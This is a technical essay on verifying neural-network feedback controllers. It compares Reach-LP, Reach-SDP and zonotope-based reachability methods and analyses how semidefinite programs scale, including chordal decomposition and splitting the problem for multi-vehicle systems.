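In the conference paper, Everett and colleagues also checked a reach-avoid property. The goal set was $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$, and the avoid set contained all positions of 0.35 or more, though they don't say at which steps it applied. Reach-SDP verified the property with and without the 16 cells, while Reach-LP verified it only with them.

This result helps explain the large error figures. If the error refers to the last step, the Reach-SDP box had an area of at most 0.25, since it fit inside the goal. The box around the sampled states was 207 times smaller, so its area was at most about 0.0012, that of a square with sides of 0.035. The controller had brought all the trajectories almost to one point, so even a small excess in area produced a large relative error.

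If the error compounds evenly over five steps, an error of 206 means overestimating the area 2.9-fold at each step, and an error of 848 means overestimating it 3.9-fold. The two methods therefore differ less per step than in total.

### "Ten times tighter in half the time"

The conference abstract claims a tenfold reduction in conservatism in half the computation time compared with the state of the art. The numbers are correct, since $206/19.87 \approx 10$ and $9.87/20.31 \approx 0.49$. But they set Reach-LP with 16 cells against Reach-SDP with one. Comparing like with like gives a different picture:

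| Conference figures | Reach-LP's error relative to Reach-SDP | Reach-LP's speed relative to Reach-SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither partitioned | 4.1 times larger | 32 times faster |
| Both partitioned | 1.03 times larger | 35 times faster |
| Reach-LP partitioned, Reach-SDP not | 10 times smaller | 2 times faster |

The tenfold reduction thus comes from partitioning, which helps Reach-SDP just as much. Reach-LP is a little over 30 times faster. An engineer with 20 seconds of computing time can still rely on the abstract's claim, because only Reach-LP can process 16 cells in that time. This does not mean that the linear relaxation is tighter.

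The caption above the conference results mistakenly describes partitioned Reach-LP as ten times faster and twice as tight, while the table beside it shows twice as fast and ten times as tight.

### Why the journal figures differ

The abstract of the journal article raises the claim to a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computation time. The new table supports this, with an error 6.1 times smaller and a computation 162 times faster, but it again compares Reach-LP on 16 cells with Reach-SDP on one. With both methods partitioned, Reach-LP is about 2,500 times faster, but its error is now 2.8 times larger, whereas the two errors were nearly equal in the conference paper. Without partitioning, the caption gives a speedup of 4,000, although the times in the table give about 2,500.

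Most of the speedup comes from the formula for boxes. With a linear programming solver, which returns the same sets, the journal times are about a third of the conference times, presumably because of a faster processor and changes to the code. The formula makes the computation another 13 times faster. The formula isn't available for an octagon, and the factor of 162 shrinks to about 13.

The larger errors of Reach-LP probably come from the input limits. In the conference paper, Everett and colleagues replaced the upper bound on the input by

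$$\min\!\left(\bar k^\top x + \bar d,\; \bar u\right).$$

Maximizing this expression is still a linear program, and the clipping does not loosen the bounds. But the earlier version handled only one limit for each bound, and its code stopped with an error if the other limit also applied, which did not happen in the experiments. The journal version handles both limits by appending two ReLU layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. Everett and colleagues note that this can loosen the bounds, because CROWN must also enclose the added neurons between lines. They recommend a lower slope of zero for these neurons, which keeps the bounds within the limits.

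They don't explain why Reach-SDP took twice as long as before, or why its error with 16 cells fell from 19.35 to 12 while its error with one cell hardly changed. Possible reasons include a retrained network, different samples and a different way of cutting the cells.

The journal article also changes the verification test, widening the goal to $[-0.5, 0.5] \times [-0.25, 0.25]$. It lists "Reach-LP and Reach-SDP-Partition" as the methods that verify this goal, but probably means the partitioned versions of both. Read literally, the list includes Reach-LP, which has an error of 1,590, and omits plain Reach-SDP, which met a stricter goal in the conference paper.

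### How much of the error comes from boxes

Everett and colleagues describe the sets in their double-integrator comparison as rectangles, and they note that better facet directions would improve both methods. Hu and colleagues had used octagons in their preprint. The choice of shape makes a large difference for this plant, even if the loop follows the regulator's law exactly and every bound is exact. If the loop starts from a square around the origin and an upright box encloses the states at each step, the box after five steps has about 760 times the area of the smallest upright box around the states that are actually reachable. Splitting the starting square into 16 cells reduces this factor to about 60.

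The network in the experiment starts from a different region, where the law doesn't hold, so these numbers don't predict its errors. But they show that boxes alone can cause errors as large as those in the table, without any looseness from the neurons. This could also explain why the partitioned methods nearly tie in the conference paper. Few neurons switch within a small cell, so both relaxations are almost exact there, and the remaining error comes from the wrapping effect, which is the same for both.

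The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how tight Reach-SDP is with well-chosen facets. Octagons would have doubled the number of semidefinite programs per step and increased the number of multipliers that describe the current set in each program from 6 to 28 (not counting the useless diagonal ones). Reach-LP could no longer have used its formula.

The runtimes also call for caution. Everett and colleagues wrote Reach-SDP in Python with cvxpy, a modeling language that translates each program into the form a solver expects, and solved it with the commercial solver MOSEK. Four facets and five steps require 20 programs, so the 20.31 seconds reported in the conference paper come to about one second per program. The matrix in each program has only 15 rows if it includes the clipping neurons, so much of that second may have gone into translation, which a reusable model would largely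 avoid. The tables don't list translation and solving times separately.

### Which facts the semidefinite program had

Neither paper by Everett and colleagues states whether their version of Reach-SDP includes the coupling multipliers of Hu and colleagues or uses local bounds, although both affected the results in the small loops. Reach-LP always uses local bounds because CROWN needs them to construct the lines that bound each activation function.

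A second comparison offers a clue. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, the source of the 79 percent figure for Reach-SDP after two steps, reports these results on its double integrator:

| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 0.032 s | 3.34 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 2.297 s | 0.23 |
| Reach-SDP | 108.77 s | 0.79 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 5,222.91 s | 0.33 |

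With partitioning, Reach-LP is not only about 2,300 times faster here but also tighter. This should be impossible for a version of Reach-SDP with local bounds if both methods use the same cells and facets. Every bound that Reach-LP proves is a sum of linear inequalities with nonnegative weights: the upper and lower lines of the neurons, and the facets of the current set. A semidefinite program that contains the same inequalities can choose the same weights, so its optimum is at least as good. (Products of the polytope's slacks can reproduce each single slack, so describing the current set by products loses nothing.)

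This version of Reach-SDP probably lacked local bounds, though different cells or an imprecise solver could also explain the result. In an earlier paper, Zhang and Xu tested their own method against the software of Everett and colleagues. If the hybrid-zonotope comparison used that software again, the 2021 Reach-SDP figures probably come from the basic program too. A version with local bounds would be tighter and possibly faster.

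### Sets that keep their shape

Methods based on zonotopes avoid the box problem altogether, since they need no facet directions. Zhang and Xu describe the states by a constrained zonotope,

$$\{\,G\xi + q \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1,\; F\xi = g\,\}.$$

The entries of $\xi$ are called factors. Each column of $G$, called a generator, stretches the set in one direction, and the equations $F\xi = g$ remove parts of it. Every bounded convex polytope can be written this way. A linear map changes only $G$ and $q$, so rotating a square gives exactly the rotated square, not a larger box around it.

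Their approximate method encloses each switching neuron in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the line above it, which adds four factors and three equations per switching neuron. The network's output and the state it came from share the same factors, so the plant equation combines each state only with inputs that the relaxation allows for it. A linear program tests whether the resulting set meets an avoid set by finding the smallest bound on $|\xi_i|$ for which the two sets share a point. If this bound exceeds 1, the sets don't meet.

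On the two-neuron loop, the triangles give $[-0.5, 0.5]$, the same interval as the semidefinite program without coupling multipliers, so the method describes the neurons no better than Reach-SDP does. On the double integrator, however, Zhang and Xu report an error more than 20 times smaller than that of partitioned Reach-LP, in about half the time. Much of this gain probably comes from keeping the shape of the set from one step to the next. But the description of the set grows with time. For a network with ten neurons that all switch at every step, it gains 200 factors and 150 equations in five steps, unless the engineer simplifies the set along the way. Zhang and Xu point to existing methods for this.

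### Exact sets on the double integrator

Zhang and Xu's exact method, which cuts the set wherever a neuron switches, returns a list of convex pieces. A hybrid zonotope stores the list in one expression. It adds binary factors, each either $-1$ or 1, and every permitted combination of their values selects one piece. The hybrid-zonotope method computes the same sets in about half the time.

Because the sets are exact, the safety check produces no false alarms. The loop avoids the unsafe region if and only if a certain minimum exceeds 1 at every step. Finding this minimum requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time, but commercial solvers often handle it well.

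The exact set also provides a baseline for every convex method. Letting the binary factors take any value between $-1$ and 1 turns the hybrid zonotope into the convex hull of the reachable set. No polytope or ellipsoid that contains the reachable set can be smaller than this hull. Relaxing only some of the binary factors gives a set between the exact one and its hull, with less computation.

In the worst case, this construction adds on the order of $2^n$ binary and $4^n$ continuous generators for a network with $n$ neurons. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this exponential growth by representing the network itself as a hybrid zonotope, with one binary generator per neuron. For a network with two inputs and one output, the representation also has $2 + 4n$ continuous generators and $3n$ constraints.

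The test case was again a double integrator with one-second steps. Its controller, a network with hidden layers of four and eight neurons, imitated a predictive controller. The representation needs 50 continuous generators, 12 binary generators and 36 constraints, while the earlier construction could need thousands of binary generators and millions of continuous ones. Over five steps there are 60 binary generators, which would allow $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$, combinations. Only eight occur, so the exact set of trajectories over the five steps consists of at most eight convex pieces.

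This is a strong argument against using Reach-SDP on loops of this size. The worst-case growth that motivates a relaxation barely occurs here, because few neurons switch within the initial set and most combinations of switches are impossible. An exact method then gives a better answer than any convex relaxation. But an engineer who doesn't know which combinations occur can't tell in advance whether the growth will stay this small in a larger network.

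### What the competition tools use

The same preference for set-based methods appears in the ARCH competition, which regularly compares software for verifying dynamical systems and has a category for neural network controllers. CORA, JuliaReach and NNV are regular participants in that category. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose boundaries can curve, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with polynomial enclosures of the plant's motion. NNV uses star sets, a family that includes constrained zonotopes, and Zhang and Xu adapted their treatment of the ReLU from earlier work on star sets. All three tools accept nonlinear continuous-time plants, unlike the published form of Reach-SDP, and none relies on semidefinite programming to enclose the network.

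## Deeper networks and larger plants

The largest network in the 2020 tests had 64 hidden neurons, and the largest plant had six state variables. The size of the semidefinite program determines how far Reach-SDP can go beyond that. In the formulation of Hu and colleagues, a loop with $n_x$ states, $n$ hidden neurons and $n_u$ control inputs needs a matrix of order

$$n_x + n + 2n_u + 1.$$

(The preprint counts the $2n_u$ clipping neurons in the length of the stacked vector but omits them from the order of the matrix.) With $N = n + 2n_u$ ReLUs in total, there are $3N$ multipliers for single neurons and $N(N-1)/2$ coupling multipliers:

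| Loop | Matrix order | ReLUs | Single-neuron multipliers | Coupling multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, preprint | 20 | 17 | 51 | 136 |
| Double integrator, conference version | 45 | 42 | 126 | 861 |
| Quadrotor | 77 | 70 | 210 | 2,415 |

The matrix grows in proportion to the network, but the number of coupling multipliers grows with its square.

### What the solver does with these numbers

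MOSEK, the solver in all these experiments, uses an interior-point method. It keeps the matrix strictly negative definite while it moves toward the best bound, and usually needs a few dozen iterations whatever the size of the problem. In each iteration it solves a system of linear equations with one equation per unknown, which takes about $m^3/3$ multiplications for $m$ unknowns.

With all the coupling multipliers, $m$ is roughly $N^2/2$, so the work per iteration grows like $N^6$. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work by about 64 and the memory for the equations by 16. The quadrotor's 2,625 neuron multipliers require about 6 billion multiplications per iteration, or 0.6 seconds at 10 billion per second. With two layers of 100 neurons each instead of 32, its network would have 21,733 multipliers, each iteration would take almost six minutes, and the equations alone would take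 up 3.8 gigabytes of memory.

Dropping the coupling multipliers leaves only $3N$ unknowns, so the work grows like $N^3$. For the quadrotor, solving the equations then takes about 2,000 times less computation, although other matrix operations take a larger share of the time. The bound remains valid but may be looser, as it was in the loop with two identical neurons.

An engineer can also couple neurons only within the same layer, which leaves 998 of the quadrotor's 2,415 pairs and reduces the work per iteration about tenfold. If local bounds remove half of the neurons from the program, the work falls by a factor of 64.

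### One to ten hidden layers

To measure how runtime depends on depth, Everett and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each for the double integrator and averaged the runtime over five trials. With ten layers, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds. Reach-LP took between 0.6 and 0.74 seconds for every network, because its linear program has only two variables at any depth and the bounds on such narrow layers take little computation. The plot omits partitioned Reach-SDP, which would have taken about 3.6 hours for the deepest network with 16 cells.

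Based on a plot, they write that Reach-SDP's runtime "appears to grow exponentially", whereas the theory of interior-point methods predicts polynomial growth. In the same paper's main comparison, Reach-SDP took 20.31 seconds for a network with two layers of five neurons. The increase to 800 seconds at ten layers fits either exponential growth of 58 percent per layer or polynomial growth proportional to the depth to the power of 2.3.

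At twenty layers, the exponential curve gives a runtime of about 22 hours and the power law about 65 minutes. The power law probably underestimates the runtime of a program with all the coupling multipliers, which should eventually grow 64-fold when the depth doubles. That growth rate would give about 14 hours at twenty layers.

From two to ten layers, runtime grows much less than this theory predicts. The number of neuron multipliers rises from 102 to 1,482, which should make solving the equations take about 3,000 times as much computation, but the measured runtime rose only about 40-fold. This could be because the code omits the coupling multipliers or is slow to translate the problem for the solver. In either case, the 800-second runtime is a poor guide to how fast a carefully written version would be.

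The conference version of the Reach-SDP paper had already analyzed a network with four layers of ten neurons, which requires a program as large as one for eight layers of five neurons. This weakens Everett and colleagues' conclusion that earlier work is limited to shallow networks. Their depth experiment also reports only runtimes. The relaxation at each layer loosens the Reach-LP bounds, so a fast result for a ten-layer network may be too loose to verify anything.

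### A plant with 270 states

In their journal article, Everett and colleagues also applied Reach-LP to a system with 270 states to show that it can handle high-dimensional systems. The formula for boxes makes this easy, even though a box in 270 dimensions has 540 facets.

For the same box, Reach-SDP would need to solve 540 semidefinite programs per step, each with a matrix of order at least 271 before counting any neurons. Describing the current box by all products of its slacks takes 145,530 multipliers, and their equations would take up about 170 gigabytes. The shorter description for boxes needs only 270 multipliers.

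Switching to ellipsoids doesn't solve the problem. An ellipsoid in 270 dimensions has 36,855 unknowns for its shape and center, and storing the equations for them takes about 11 gigabytes. Each step requires only one program, but it is far larger than any in the 2020 paper.

The 270-state test measures the speed of the linear method. It doesn't show that splitting the initial set, the method's usual remedy for loose bounds, still works with this many states. Halving each of the 270 axes would produce about $10^{81}$ cells, so an engineer could split only a few selected axes.

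### Splitting the matrix along the layers

Most entries of the matrix can be zero if the engineer leaves out the coupling between different layers. A neuron's constraints then involve only its own layer and the one before it. This makes it possible to replace the large matrix condition with several small ones. A matrix with three rows illustrates the idea:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

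Both matrices on the right are negative semidefinite, so their sum is too. Each has only a $2 \times 2$ block of nonzero entries, so the solver can check the blocks separately. The middle entry of the sum, $-2$, belongs to both blocks, and the solver must find a way to split it between them.

Such a division always exists if the pattern of nonzero entries is chordal. The pattern defines a graph with one point for each row and an edge between two points if the corresponding entry may be nonzero. The pattern is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has an edge between two points that are not neighbors on the cycle. Each small block corresponds to a maximal clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other and to which no other point can be added. A matrix with a chordal pattern is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of negative semidefinite matrices, one for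 each maximal clique, that are nonzero only in the rows and columns of their clique.

*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies this theorem to DeepSDP, the predecessor of Reach-SDP. It describes the pattern of nonzero entries and adds connections where necessary to make it chordal. It proves that the resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, has a solution exactly when the original program does, so the decomposition loses no tightness.

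The same idea works for the half-space programs of Reach-SDP. Each block contains two consecutive layers and the constant 1, and the states count as the layer before the first hidden one. The next state enters only through linear terms, which don't connect any layers. The resulting sizes are:

| Loop | Full matrix | Largest block | All coupling pairs | Pairs within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, four layers of 10 | 45 | 21 | 861 | 180 |
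| Double integrator, ten layers of 5 | 55 | 11 | 1,326 | 100 |
| Quadrotor, two layers of 32 | 77 | 65 | 2,415 | 998 |

Deep, narrow networks benefit most from a solver that takes advantage of the blocks. Each additional layer of five neurons adds a block of order 11, so the solver's running time is roughly proportional to the depth. The quadrotor's network is wide and has only two hidden layers, so its largest block is almost as large as the full matrix.

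The pattern is more complicated when the next set is an ellipsoid. The matrix condition then connects the states at the start of the chain with the clipped inputs at the end, which closes the chain into a ring. The ring has no shortcuts, so the engineer has to add some, for example by connecting the last layer to every earlier one. The added entries may be zero, so they don't change the condition, but they do enlarge the blocks. For the quadrotor, the largest block then has order 68, compared with 83 for the full matrix.

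The decomposition also adds computation. Neighboring blocks overlap in one layer and the constant, and the solver has to divide every entry of the overlap between them. For a layer of ten neurons, this adds 66 unknowns. If the blocks are small and the overlaps large, merging some blocks again can be faster. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* uses COSMO, a solver that splits the matrix and merges blocks automatically. The paper also points out that the separate conditions allow distributed computation.

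Tightness can still suffer from leaving out the coupling between layers, because "equivalent" refers to a program with the same multipliers. With a coupling multiplier for every pair of neurons, any entry may be nonzero, and there is only one block. However, coupling within layers can pass information from one layer to the next. Suppose two identical neurons each feed one neuron in a second layer:

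$$y_1 = y_2 = \max(0, x), \qquad y_3 = \max(0, y_1), \qquad y_4 = \max(0, y_2), \qquad u = y_3 - y_4.$$

The control input is always zero. Write $a = y_3 - y_4$ and $d = y_1 - y_2$. The coupling inequality for the first layer is $-d^2 \ge 0$, and the one for the second layer is $ad - a^2 \ge 0$. With the same weight $\lambda$ for both, the weighted sum satisfies

$$a + \lambda(ad - a^2) - \lambda d^2 \;\le\; a - \tfrac34\lambda a^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

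This proves $u \le 1/(3\lambda)$, which approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. Coupling neurons from different layers is unnecessary here, although it might still help with other networks.

### A separate program for each vehicle

Some large plants consist of several smaller ones, such as a group of drones or a line of trucks. If ten quadrotors each use a copy of the same network, one program covering all ten has a matrix of order 761 and 244,650 coupling multipliers. Ten separate programs each have a matrix of order 77, with 24,150 coupling multipliers in total.

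If the drones do not influence each other, the separate programs give exactly the same bounds on each drone's own state. This holds even if the joint program couples neurons from different drones, as long as each drone's current set is independent of the others. To see why, suppose the joint program proves a bound on the first drone, and insert the values from a real run into all the variables of the other drones. Take neuron $i$ from the first drone and neuron $j$ from another. The coupling inequality between them, written out, is

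$$(v_i y_i - y_i^2) + (v_j y_j - y_j^2) + y_j(y_i - v_i) + y_i(y_j - v_j) \ge 0.$$

The values for neuron $j$ are now fixed numbers. The second term is zero, and $y_j$ and $y_j - v_j$ are nonnegative. The rest is a sum of the three basic facts about neuron $i$, with weights that the first drone's own program allows. Products of slacks from two drones become multiples of the first drone's slacks in the same way. The separate program can therefore repeat the proof.

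This argument fails when the vehicles interact or when the safety requirement involves more than one of them. Consider an invented leader and follower with states $x$ and $y$, both starting anywhere between $-1$ and 1:

$$x^+ = 0.5x, \qquad y^+ = x.$$

A separate analysis of the follower treats the leader's state as a disturbance with known limits. After one step, it places the leader in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and the follower in $[-1, 1]$. Both intervals are exact, but together they allow a gap $y^+ - x^+$ of up to 1.5. The real gap is $0.5x$, which never exceeds 0.5. If the vehicles collide at a gap of 1, the separate analysis wrongly reports a possible collision.

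Analyzing neighboring vehicles in pairs, with the gap included as a facet direction, fixes this and gives the exact limit of 0.5 here. For two quadrotors, the joint matrix has order 153, with 9,730 coupling multipliers. A line of ten vehicles has nine neighboring pairs, so the number of programs grows linearly with the length of the line, while each program stays the same size. The bounds on the influence of vehicles outside a pair still do not account for how the states of those vehicles are related to the states of the pair.

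### Bounding a whole layer at once

CROWN bounds every neuron separately, but a quadratic constraint can sometimes give a better linear bound for a whole layer without a solver. Suppose a layer has $n$ neurons whose inputs $v_i$ lie in a ball of radius $r$ around zero, $\sum_i v_i^2 \le r^2$. We want an upper bound on the sum of their outputs.

Taken alone, each input ranges from $-r$ to $r$. The upper line for each ReLU is therefore $y_i \le (v_i + r)/2$, and adding these lines gives

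$$\sum_i y_i \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i v_i + \tfrac12\, n r.$$

This allows every input to be at its limit at once, which the ball rules out. To use the ball, give its inequality a multiplier $\gamma$ and give the equation $v_i y_i - y_i^2 = 0$ the same multiplier, $4\gamma$, for every neuron. The weighted sum is then

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac12 v_i\right) + \gamma\Big(r^2 - \sum_i v_i^2\Big) + 4\gamma \sum_i \left(v_i y_i - y_i^2\right)$$
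$$= -4\gamma \sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac12 v_i - \tfrac{1}{8\gamma}\right)^2 + \gamma r^2 + \frac{n}{16\gamma}.$$

The best choice is $\gamma = \sqrt n/(4r)$, which proves

$$\sum_i y_i \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_i v_i + \tfrac12 \sqrt n\, r.$$

The slope is the same as before, but the constant is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. For 100 neurons, it falls from $50r$ to $5r$. Since the bound is linear in the inputs, CROWN can propagate it back through the earlier layers by substitution, with almost no extra computation.

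How much this helps a control loop depends on the plant. The inputs to the first layer are weighted sums of the states, so when there are few states, many of these inputs can approach their limits together. If the states fill a ball and the neurons' weight vectors have equal length and point evenly in all directions, the constant shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n_x}$. This factor is only 1.4 for the double integrator and 2.4 for the quadrotor, but more than 16 for a plant with 270 states.

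The gain also depends on the shape of the sets. If the layer's inputs fill a box, the smallest ball around the box has a radius $\sqrt n$ times the box's half-width, so the two bounds are equally loose. Reach-LP accepts a ball as the initial set but returns a box or another polytope after the first step. Keeping the gain over several steps would require propagating ellipsoids, as Hu and colleagues did for the quadrotor.

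In the other combination of the two approaches, Khalife and colleagues passed local bounds from semidefinite programs to α-CROWN. This method has no such dependence on balls, but they did not test it in a feedback loop.
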